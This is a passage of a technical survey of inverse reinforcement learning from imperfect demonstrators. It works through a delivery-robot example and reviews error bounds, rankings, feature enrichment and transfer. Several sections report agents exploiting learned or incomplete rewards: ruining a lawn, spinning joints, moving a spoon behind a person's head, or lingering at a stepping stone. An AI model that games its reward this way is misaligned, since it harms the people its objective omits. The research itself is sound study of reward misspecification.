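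Together, the terms on the right limit how far the learner can fall short of the optimum. If the demonstrator falls short by more than this limit, the learner must outperform the demonstrator.

The delivery operator's shortfall is 0.08. A robot that chooses Path on 95% of mornings and Stay on the rest falls 0.04 below the optimum on urgent deliveries, so if the learned reward is exact, the condition guarantees that the robot beats the operator. Without the damage feature, the second term is at least 0.8, so there is no guarantee. A robot can also beat the operator without meeting the condition. For example, choosing Path on 80% of mornings and Street on 20% gives a feature gap of 0.2 but still earns 0.296.

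For a given reward error, the condition is easier to meet when the demonstrator is worse, but worse demonstrations may also make the reward harder to learn. As in Syed and Schapire's guarantee, the same reward error matters more in longer tasks. Nobody can check the condition in advance, because it depends on the true reward.

Brown and colleagues therefore concentrate on making the reward more accurate. They show that if each comparison rules out a random half of the remaining weights, ten comparisons rule out 99.9%. Comparisons between noise levels, however, do not rule out random halves. In the robot's task, the average features at every noise level lie on a straight line between the operator's averages and those of a random choice, so comparing more noise levels only repeats the same constraint.

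### Bounds when an optimal expert is present

A ranking shows who did better but not by how much. *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that observes one optimal expert and several worse ones, and knows a limit ξᵢ on how much worse each one is. Its example is a racing team with professionals, test drivers and trainees. A reward is feasible if it makes the optimal expert's policy optimal and keeps the value of every other expert's policy within ξᵢ of the optimum from every state.

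Suppose a flawless delivery operator always chooses Path and a colleague always chooses Street. From the flawless operator's record, a learner can infer only that Path is at least as good as Street. If the learner also knows that the colleague earns at most 0.12 less, the colleague's record limits Path's advantage to 0.12.

In the simplest example from Poiani and colleagues, two actions have unknown rewards between 0 and 1. Observing which action the optimal expert takes rules out half of all possible pairs of rewards. If a second expert takes the other action, and its reward is known to be at most 0.5 below the optimal one, this rules out a quarter of the remaining pairs. If the limit were 0.1 instead, it would rule out 81% of them.

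An expert who behaves exactly like the optimal one adds no information. The most informative experts behave very differently but perform almost as well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024), a preprint of the same work, shows that the learner must also estimate how often the worse experts take each action, which requires more data when they take some actions only rarely.

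### Bounds without an optimal expert

In May 2026, Kim and colleagues removed the need for an optimal expert. Each demonstrator k comes with a declared bound εₖ on its shortfall. Let dₖ(s, a) be the discounted share of time that the demonstrator spends taking action a in state s. Its normalised value under a reward r is then r·dₖ, and its shortfall is

SubOpt(r, dₖ) = max over d of r·d − r·dₖ

where d ranges over everything a policy could do. The feasible reward set contains every r for which SubOpt(r, dₖ) ≤ εₖ for all demonstrators. To fix the scale, rewards must be non-negative and add up to 1 over all state–action pairs.

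Linear constraints can describe this set. A reward r belongs to it if some list of state values v satisfies

v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)v(s′) for every s and a

(1 − γ) Σ μ₀(s)v(s) − r·dₖ ≤ εₖ for every k

where μ₀ gives the probability of each starting state. The first constraint makes v at least as high as the value of any policy. The second keeps each demonstrator within its declared bound. Each new demonstrator adds one more constraint of the second type.

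Suppose each of the robot's plans has its own reward, and the rewards sum to 0.52, as the true values do. The learner knows that Stay and Lawn are worth 0, but not how the 0.52 is divided between Street and Path. Path is better than Street if it is worth more than 0.26.

| Information, added row by row | Possible value of Path | Largest possible lead for Street |
|---|---|---|
| The operator earns at most 0.08 below the best | 0.211 to 0.320 | 0.098 |
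| A colleague who chooses Path on 60% of mornings and Stay on 40% earns at most 0.128 below the best | 0.245 to 0.320 | 0.030 |
| The operator does better than someone who always chooses Street | 0.284 to 0.320 | None |

The colleague earns only 0.192 a day, less than the operator, but still improves the estimate. If Street were much better than Path, the colleague would lose more than 0.128 by never using Street. The last row adds a ranking, which establishes that Path is the better plan. Kim and colleagues also allow rankings as linear constraints.

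Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge the feasible set. It removes at least one reward exactly when the new bound is smaller than the new demonstrator's worst shortfall under any reward still in the set. Kim and colleagues also give a simpler condition, which is sufficient but not necessary:

ε′ < α / |Z|

Here ε′ is the new bound, Z is the set of state–action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and α is the share of time the new demonstrator spends outside Z. A reward of 1/|Z| on every pair in Z and zero elsewhere makes all the earlier demonstrators optimal. The new demonstrator loses α/|Z| under this reward, so a bound below α/|Z| rules the reward out. This condition is demanding, because if earlier demonstrators visited 100 pairs and the new one spends 20% of its time elsewhere, its bound has to be below 0.002.

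### Recovering the right rewards

A smaller set is useful only if the remaining rewards lead to good behaviour. Kim and colleagues measure this by the gap, the truly optimal policy's largest shortfall under any feasible reward. If the gap is zero, that policy is optimal under every reward in the set. They prove two limits on the gap, assuming that the declared bounds don't exclude the target rewards.

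One limit applies when the demonstrators, taken together, come close to optimal behaviour:

Gap ≤ min (‖d − d*‖₁ + ε)

Here d* describes the optimal policy, and the minimum is over all weighted averages of the demonstrators, where d is their weighted average behaviour and ε is the weighted average of their bounds. Under any feasible reward, the average demonstrator loses at most ε, and the optimal policy's value differs from the average demonstrator's by at most the distance between them. This limit is useless for the robot because the operator's distance from choosing Path every morning is 1, already as large as the gap can be, and the colleague's distance and bound add up to slightly more than 1.

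The other limit does not need any demonstrator, or any average of demonstrators, to be close to optimal. Take any reward r̃ under which the optimal policy falls short by more than δ. Suppose that for each such r̃ there is a reference reward r′ under which the optimal policy really is optimal, and a demonstrator k that meets two conditions:

- (r̃ − r′)·(d* − dₖ) > 0, so the optimal policy's lead over the demonstrator is larger under r̃ than under r′.
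- SubOpt(r′, dₖ) is between εₖ − δ and εₖ, so the demonstrator has almost used up its bound under r′.

The gap is then at most δ. The proof splits the demonstrator's shortfall under the wrong reward into three parts:

SubOpt(r̃, dₖ) = SubOpt(r̃, d*) + (r̃ − r′)·(d* − dₖ) + SubOpt(r′, dₖ)

These parts are, respectively, more than δ, more than zero, and at least εₖ − δ. Their sum is greater than εₖ, so the demonstrator's bound rules out r̃.

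For example, someone who always chooses Street never shows the robot its best plan. Suppose they declare their true shortfall, 0.12, as their bound. A wrong reward might value Lawn at 0.26, Path at 0.20 and Street at 0.06, which makes Street's shortfall 0.20. With the true reward as the reference, this shortfall has three parts: Lawn's lead over Path of 0.06, the 0.02 increase in Path's lead over Street, and the original shortfall of 0.12. The total exceeds the declared bound, so the Street user's demonstration rules out a reward that values Lawn this highly.

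This result requires demonstrators who together expose every seriously wrong reward. Kim and colleagues prove that a finite number of demonstrators can be enough if a slightly stronger version of this condition holds. The result also requires nearly exact bounds on error, because a demonstrator with a very loose bound would never err by close to the amount the bound allows.

### Why pooling the demonstrations can fail

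Maximum-entropy methods for several demonstrators typically assume that everyone pursues the same reward with different amounts of noise, then choose the reward that makes all the demonstrations most likely. A large group of poor demonstrators can therefore outweigh a good one.

Suppose a careful operator chooses Path on 95% of mornings and Street on 5%, while ten others always choose Street. Path is then chosen on fewer than 9% of all mornings, so a model that assumes all eleven are equally noisy infers that Street is much better. Assuming more noise for the other ten only raises the number of such operators needed to outweigh the careful one. Bounds avoid this problem because each constraint must hold separately. If the careful operator's declared bound is 0.006, Street can be better than Path by at most 0.0063, however many people with loose bounds always choose Street.

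Kim and colleagues use a similar example to prove that the maximum-entropy estimate can still have a large error even when their own bound on the gap is arbitrarily close to zero. Their proof assumes the noise levels are fixed in advance. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024), Mark Beliaev and Ramtin Pedarsani instead estimate both the noise and the bias in each demonstrator's reward, so the proof does not directly cover their method.

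Rankings can fail for a similar reason. In another example, one demonstrator always takes the best of three actions, two almost always take a mediocre one, and a fourth always takes the worst. The ranking places the first three above the fourth but doesn't compare them with each other. T-REX's loss then gives all the reward to the mediocre action, because rewarding that action helps to explain two comparisons, while rewarding the best action mainly explains one.

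This example favours the method based on bounds, because it is given a bound of zero for the best demonstrator, which means that this person is optimal. If the ranking also placed the best demonstrator above the mediocre ones, minimising T-REX's loss would assign all the reward to the best action. Rankings are less suitable when people have different specialities but are equally good overall, because there may be no way to order them.

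### Tests with shortcuts and arithmetic

Kim and colleagues choose the reward in the feasible set that gives the demonstrators the largest average lead over a baseline policy known or assumed to be much worse, such as acting at random.

They first tested this on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts. In one experiment, each new demonstrator knew one more shortcut than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew only one shortcut, and no two knew the same one. Every demonstrator supplied 100 runs of up to 40 steps. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps.

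| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more shortcut | Bounds | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more shortcut | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a different shortcut | Bounds | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a different shortcut | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The experiment with different shortcuts is the more important test, because no demonstrator came close to knowing them all. The bounds method combined their knowledge, while maximum entropy barely improved. One weakness of the measure is that a constant reward would get a perfect score of zero. The rule for choosing a reward avoids constant ones, but a low score still doesn't prove that the learned reward would be useful for training. Kim and colleagues left out the ranking method, but they report that it did worse than both.

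The other experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score solutions to arithmetic problems. Each solution called up to five tools, such as addition and division. Each of five demonstrators could use one tool correctly and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. After training, the model scored a correct solution and one with a single wrong tool name. With the bounds method, it scored the correct solution higher 64% of the time after learning from one demonstrator and 75% after learning from all five. The average was 70%, compared with 32% for maximum entropy and 50% for random guessing.

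The comparison does not isolate the effect of the bounds. The bounds method also received a baseline solution with "unknown" in place of every tool, and it was trained to widen the demonstrators' lead over that baseline. This gave it direct evidence that "unknown" was bad, while the maximum-entropy method had to treat "unknown" as something the demonstrators had chosen. A fairer test would give both methods the baseline. The experiment also only scored solutions and did not train a model to produce them.

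### If the declared bounds are wrong

Both experiments used a declared bound of 0.1 for every demonstrator, regardless of skill. This was too loose for the optimal demonstrator on the grid, whose true shortfall was zero, so the method can tolerate some looseness. Kim and colleagues did not test other bounds.

The robot example shows why bounds that are too tight are more dangerous. The operator's true shortfall is 0.08, and the true value of Path is 0.320. The table shows what a learner would infer from the operator alone under different declared bounds.

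| Declared bound | Possible value of Path |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.138 to 0.409 |
| 0.08 | 0.211 to 0.320 |
| 0.04 | 0.247 to 0.276 |
| 0.02 | No reward fits |

A bound of 0.16 leaves more uncertainty but keeps the true reward in the set. A bound of 0.04 gives a precise but wrong answer, and the calculation doesn't reveal the mistake because the set is empty only when the bound is below 0.026.

When the true bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and gradually tightening them while watching for violated constraints and checking performance on separate data. For the robot, constraints would be violated only after the bound fell below a third of its correct value, long after the learner had excluded the true reward. Checking performance could catch the error earlier, but only if someone can recognise good performance.

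Poiani and colleagues show that some bounds can be calculated without knowing the reward. If a worse expert pursues the same reward as the optimal one but uses a discount factor of γ′ instead of γ, the shortfall is at most

2|γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, no shortfall can exceed 10. The formula gives a bound of about 1.8 for an expert who uses a discount factor of 0.89, but for one who uses 0.8 it gives 10, which rules out nothing. They derive another bound for experts whose action probabilities are always close to the optimal expert's. That bound is tightest for experts who behave almost identically to the optimal one, but these experts reveal the least. Both calculations need information about the optimal expert that Kim and colleagues' learner does not have.

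In most applications, a person would therefore have to estimate the bounds, and underestimating one demonstrator's error can change the robot's decision. Suppose the learner has the correct bound for the operator but also observes someone who always chooses Street, and is given an error bound of zero for that person. The value of Path must then lie between 0.211 and 0.26, so every reward left in the set makes Street at least as good as Path. The robot could then use Street every morning and earn 0.2, less than the operator whose mistakes it was supposed to avoid.

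## Mixing policies compared with enriching the features

Bounds and rankings help with an expert's mistakes, but they cannot make up for an unrecorded feature. A designer can then either mix policies, which keeps the learner's measured behaviour close to the expert's, or enrich the features, which gives the learner a better description of what matters.

### The robot with and without the damage feature

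Suppose the delivery robot records only the two kinds of parcel. As before, the mixture that matches the operator's deliveries appears to be worth 0.24 but is worth only 0.08, because it ruins the flower bed on 40% of mornings. A learner that knew the correct parcel weights and maximised the reward computed from them would do worse, because it would choose Lawn, which appears to be worth 0.4 but is worth 0.

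The table compares three methods, before and after the robot gains the damage feature.

| Method | Damage hidden | Apparent value | True value | Damage recorded | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the operator | 20% Stay, 40% Lawn, 40% Street | 0.24 | 0.08 | 10% Stay, 40% Street, 50% Path | 0.24 |
| Use known feature directions | Half Lawn, half Street | 0.30 | 0.10 | 5/9 Path, 4/9 Street | 0.267 |
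| Maximise the correct weights | Lawn | 0.40 | 0 | Path | 0.32 |

Adding the feature gains at least 0.16 under every method. Changing the method gains at most 0.10 while damage is hidden and 0.08 once the robot records it. In this example, the missing feature matters more than the choice of method.

Maximising the weights is the worst method when a feature is missing and the best when the features are complete. Mixing limits the harm from a missing feature because the robot crosses the lawn only as often as it must to match the operator's deliveries. For the same reason, mixing also limits the benefit of good features. The last row overstates the benefit of enrichment, though, because a real learner would have to infer the weights from a flawed operator.

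### How a new feature can excuse the expert

That inference can be badly wrong. Once the robot records damage, the operator is optimal under the weights (0, 0, −1), which penalise damage and give parcels no value, because Lawn scores −1 and everything else scores 0. The operator's idle mornings then look like indifference to deliveries, and a robot that maximised this reward would have no reason to leave its depot.

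Without the damage feature, the only reward that fitted the operator was zero everywhere, so an attentive observer could have noticed that something was wrong. Adding the feature removes that sign, even though the feature is correct and relevant. Before, the operator lay strictly inside the triangle of possible deliveries. The new feature adds a dimension, and the operator, who never causes damage, now lies on the flat face where damage is zero. Every point on that face is optimal for a reward that only penalizes damage, so a nonzero reward now fits the operator.

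An irrelevant feature could do the same. If the robot could also drive to the next town, and the operator never sent it there, a penalty for going there would also make the operator optimal. Abbeel and Ng point out that giving every combination of state and action its own feature makes it possible to express any reward. One such reward gives −1 for each action the expert never takes and 0 for everything else, which makes any expert optimal.

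The designer can restore the warning by adding outside knowledge, such as the requirement that both kinds of parcel have positive value. This rules out (0, 0, −1), the only reward that makes the operator optimal, so the learner has to treat some of the operator's choices as mistakes.

### Combining the two remedies

The designer can also add the damage feature and then mix policies using the known directions. MWAL would settle near 56% Path and 44% Street, and the exact shares are easy to find. If the robot chooses Path on a share p of mornings and Street on the rest, it delivers 0.8p urgent parcels and 1 − p ordinary ones a day. The smaller of these two numbers is largest when they are equal:

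0.8p = 1 − p, so p = 5/9

The robot then delivers 4/9 of a parcel of each kind, compared with the operator's 0.4, and earns 0.6 × 4/9 = 0.267. This recovers a third of what the operator lost through mistakes, without any estimate of the parcel weights.

Path alone would earn more than the mixture, but only because urgent parcels really are worth twice as much. If the weights were reversed, Path would earn 0.16, less than the operator's 0.24, while the mixture would still earn 0.267. Mixing is therefore most useful for protecting against wrong weights once the features are adequate. It protects much less against a missing feature, since half Lawn and half Street earns only 0.10.

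### When the guarantee for small errors is not enough

Abbeel and Ng describe their algorithm's performance as degrading gracefully when the features cannot quite express the reward. As in the later guarantees, the representation error, ‖ε‖∞, can count twice at every step, so apart from any error in matching, the limit on the learner's shortfall is

2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ)

For the robot this is again 0.8, more than twice what the best plan earns.

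Even a small representation error can make the limit useless if rewards are rare. An expert who collects a reward of 1 every 100 steps averages 0.01 a step. With a representation error of 0.005, the limit would allow the learner to lose all of that reward.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example. An agent can earn a large reward M at a final goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The inferred reward also gives M/20 for every step spent at a stepping stone on the way. Waiting at the stepping stone therefore earns a higher average reward than reaching the goal, so an agent that maximises the inferred reward stays there. Inverse reinforcement learning seems prone to rewarding the stepping stone by mistake, since every successful demonstration passes through it.

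Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, reach a much harsher conclusion about incomplete rewards. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, and limited resources mean that more of one eventually requires less of another. An agent optimises an objective that covers only some of these attributes. If the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because the agent could otherwise reduce it further and use the freed resources to increase an included one. Lawn is a small example, because the robot sacrifices the flower bed to deliver two more urgent parcels every ten days.

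Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when all four equal 5. A system that optimises only revenue and engagement would raise both to 7.07 and reduce the others to zero, for a utility of 14.1.

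Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when the loss has no limit. Roughly, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The person's utility then falls below any given level, whichever optimisation method the agent uses.

This does not contradict Abbeel and Ng, who assume bounded rewards and whose learner stops when its measured behaviour matches the expert's. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent never stops optimising, and the part of utility missing from its objective can grow without limit. A designer who suspects that the features are incomplete therefore has a good reason to prefer matching the expert's behaviour to maximising a reward built from those features.

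Two other precautions follow from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. One is to require the agent to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain on the listed attributes is a real gain. This would rule out Lawn, but the robot would have to notice changes in unlisted attributes, which they acknowledge is difficult.

The other option is for a person to keep revising the objective. Each time, the objective should cover the attributes that currently yield the most utility for the resources they use, which in the recommendation example are those in shortest supply. If the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough, each step increases utility even though the objective always leaves some attributes out. If the agent might waste resources, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Combining both precautions leads to the best possible state. So a designer may not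 need every feature at the start, provided someone notices which attributes are running short.

### How many demonstrations extra features require

With more features, the learner has more averages to estimate from the demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng prove that with k features, the following number of demonstrations is enough to come within ε of the expert with probability 1 − δ:

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

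Syed and Schapire's bound has no factor of k in front and uses ε′, which is ε/3 when all other errors are zero. The table compares the two bounds for ε = 1, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05. With rewards of at most 1, the highest possible value is 10, so the tolerance ε is a tenth of that.

| Features | 2004 bound | 2007 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 12,000 | about 10,800 |
| 100 | about 166,000 | about 14,900 |

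The difference comes from how each proof combines errors. Abbeel and Ng keep the Euclidean distance small, so each of the k averages must be more accurate as k grows. Syed and Schapire need only the largest error to be small. They believe their analysis would also apply to the 2004 algorithm, so the figure of 166,000 probably reflects a loose proof more than a real need for data. Under the newer bound, ten times as many features require only 38% more demonstrations.

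Both bounds are also far above what the experiments used. Abbeel and Ng's highway learner had 15 features and one two-minute demonstration of each driving style. But irrelevant features did matter in their gridworld, where a learner given the regions that had rewards in advance needed fewer demonstrations than one that had to consider all 64.

These figures concern only the accuracy of the averages. A learner that knew the robot operator's averages exactly could still infer the weights (0, 0, −1).

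### When extra features mislead the learner

Baimukashev and colleagues compared using every candidate feature with using a selected few. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, training on the true reward scored 500. Training with selected features scored 455, with all the candidates 115, and with a set picked by hand 93. But in two other balancing and swinging tasks, using all the candidates did about as well as selecting among them. The number of features does not explain the difference, because their formula gives 14 candidates for CartPole and 27 for Acrobot, one of the unaffected tasks. They suggest noise or accidental correlations as the reason.

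Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied such correlations in more detail in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained neural-network rewards on 52,326 pairwise comparisons of simulated robot runs, using the same kind of loss as T-REX, and then trained agents on those rewards.

| Task | Unseen comparisons predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
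|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching for a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the failed policy scored higher under the learned reward than the successful one. The fault was therefore in the reward, not the agent's training.

In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun far faster than anything in the training data. Joint speed has no direct effect on the true reward, but in that data it was slightly higher in good states. Removing the irrelevant joint angles and speeds greatly improved performance, which fell almost linearly with the number of these features left in.

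Removing irrelevant features did not help with feeding, because the main problem was a relevant feature in the wrong form. Most recorded runs brought the spoon to the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reduce the signed distance between them. Once the spoon reached the mouth, the agent could reduce this distance further by moving the spoon behind the person's head. An absolute distance feature would not have this flaw.

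The scratching task provides evidence for enriching the features. More comparisons, a larger network and the removal of irrelevant features all failed to produce a successful policy. Performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues added one feature recording whether the robot had just scratched correctly, even though the network already had all the measurements needed to work this out. The new feature combined those measurements in the right way, as the trees in FIRL try to do.

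Tien and colleagues also hid the food from the reward learner in a version of the feeding task, and success fell from 97% to 4%. The robot carried the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food either. A designer therefore cannot assume that the features a robot needs to do a task well are enough to learn the reward.

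Testing the reward on more data of the same kind would not have exposed these failures. With some kinds of error in the comparisons, the test accuracy was as high as with perfect comparisons, but the resulting policies were far worse. Tien and colleagues tried penalising the agent for leaving the range of the training data, but it found ways to exploit the penalty and performed even worse. They used simulated preferences collected before training began, and expect that asking for new comparisons during training would solve some of these problems.

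Later work calls this reward confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) compares it to agents in the game CoinRun, which learned to run to the right because the coin was always there. More demonstrations with the coin on the right would fit both explanations, so the coin has to be moved to tell whether the reward is for reaching it or for running right.

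*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) lets people move objects as well as the robot. In a test where a laptop and a cup started close together, every network trained on corrections to the robot alone learned a feature tied to that area of the table instead of to the laptop. Moving objects produced data that distinguished the two, but the results depended on how each network represented the scene. Graph-based networks learned a feature that covered too wide an area, and the network from FERL, the method that learns features from traces, still couldn't tie the feature to the laptop.

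If changing the scene is impractical, language can help. When Hwang and colleagues added random noise to the irrelevant parts of a real robot's state, the reward trained with their language-based relevance masks changed less than the alternatives. Deleting the supposedly irrelevant parts instead required up to a third more demonstrations for comparable results.

### Moving to a new environment

A good reward should be more useful than a mixed policy when conditions change. Suppose delays on the path mean that only 40% of urgent parcels arrive in time, so Path is worth 0.16. A robot with the true reward switches to Street and earns 0.2, while one that keeps the mixture of 5/9 Path and 4/9 Street earns 0.178. But a robot whose reward leaves out damage would cross every lawn on its new round.

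*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) tests how well inferred rewards transfer to new environments. Its learner chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task, to reveal as much as possible about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In one experiment, every method received 100 demonstrations from randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. Villin and colleagues then tested the results in 1,000 unseen environments. The table gives the worst loss across those 1,000 environments, multiplied by 100, for training sets whose environments differed from one another evenly or unevenly.

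| Method | Training environments | Even differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRL, environments chosen actively | 10 | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, each environment in turn | 10 | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Imitation designed for changing environments | 10 | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| IRL | 1 | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the expert's actions | 1 | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Rewards learned in ten environments transferred better than imitation did, but a reward learned in one environment did worse than copying the expert's actions. Inferring a reward therefore doesn't guarantee transfer. The learner also needs expert demonstrations from different conditions, or features that leave little ambiguity.

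Villin and colleagues gave their learner a separate feature for every state and action, which leaves the most room for ambiguity. Levine and colleagues used features with far more structure, and their rewards carried over to new roads. No method in the table returned a mixed policy, but a mixed policy would have the same problem as the copied policy, because it matches the expert only where the expert acted.

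Some of the most informative environments were ones where the expert failed. In a set of 100 mazes, the learner often chose ones where walls blocked every goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that all the reachable squares had the same reward. When the learner chose its mazes, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as it did with 100 when it took the mazes in turn.

Villin and colleagues' guarantee limits the loss in a new environment and has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but had no effect on behaviour in any training environment, so more demonstrations in the training environments cannot reduce it. If the expert is slightly suboptimal, the limit also includes a term proportional to the expert's own loss, which more data cannot reduce either. Learning a transferable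 reward from a flawed expert therefore gives much the same kind of guarantee as matching that expert. The tests used simulated experts with a known level of randomness, so they did not measure how well the method works with human mistakes.

### Variation between runs and the work of inspection

A mixed policy can have a good average and still produce bad days. Without the damage feature, the mixture that matches the operator's deliveries chooses Lawn with probability 0.4 each day, so it ruins the flower bed at least once in 92% of five-day weeks (1 − 0.6⁵). The mixture of Path and Street does no damage, but in about 7% of weeks it would carry only one kind of parcel.

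Here the designer can remove the randomness by scheduling five Path days and four Street days in every nine, because the task repeats and each day is separate. Syed and colleagues prefer stationary policies to mixtures because such policies are simpler to describe and produce more natural behaviour. But converting the robot's mixture into a stationary policy would change nothing, because the robot would still choose a plan at random each morning.

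Another option is to use just one policy from the mixture. Syed and Schapire note that at least one component always meets their guarantee by itself, but which one depends on the true weights, so somebody has to inspect the policies and choose. With the robot's true weights, the policy that meets the guarantee is Path. If the two parcel weights were swapped, it would be Street.

Richer features make this inspection harder. By Abbeel and Ng's argument, a designer may have to examine 11 policies when there are 10 features and 101 when there are 100. Syed and Schapire's algorithm can return many more because each round adds a policy. With the tolerances used above for the demonstrations, their bound requires about 9,300 rounds for 10 features and 18,700 for 100. The designer could reduce the number of policies to 11 and 101 with the same geometric theorem that Abbeel and Ng use.

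Watching 101 policies takes longer than reading a list of 100 weights, but it reveals more. Someone watching the Lawn policy would see the ruined flower bed, but wouldn't notice anything wrong from reading the two parcel weights. Inspecting the policies in a mixture can therefore also help people discover which feature to add.

### From symptom to remedy

The table lists the main symptoms of a failed inference. A "No" in the last column means that the symptom alone cannot distinguish between the possible causes, so the designer needs other evidence, such as an explanation from the expert or a demonstration under changed conditions.

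| Symptom | Possible causes | Remedy to try | Does the symptom separate the causes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the zero reward makes the expert optimal | Careless expert; missing feature | Model or bound the errors; ask what the record leaves out | No |
| The reward fits perfectly but gives no value to the expert's apparent goal | New feature excuses mistakes; real indifference | State which features are good or bad | No |
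| The learner matches the recorded averages but causes harm the expert avoided | Missing feature | Add the feature; until then, inspect each policy | Yes |
| The learner repeats the expert's known faults | Matching a flawed expert | Use known directions, rankings or bounds on error | Yes |
| A correction is an inefficient way to change any known feature | Missing feature; clumsy correction | Learn less from the correction; ask before teaching a feature | No |
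| The reward predicts new comparisons well but training on it fails | Irrelevant feature; relevant feature in the wrong form; hidden feature; noisy comparisons | Remove or mask features; add useful combinations; compare the agent's own runs | No |
| The reward works in training but fails in a new environment | Ambiguous reward; wrong features; wrong model of the expert | Collect demonstrations in different environments | No |
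| Average results are good but single runs are bad | Random choice among unlike policies | Use a rota or select one policy | Yes, if each bad run traces back to one component policy |
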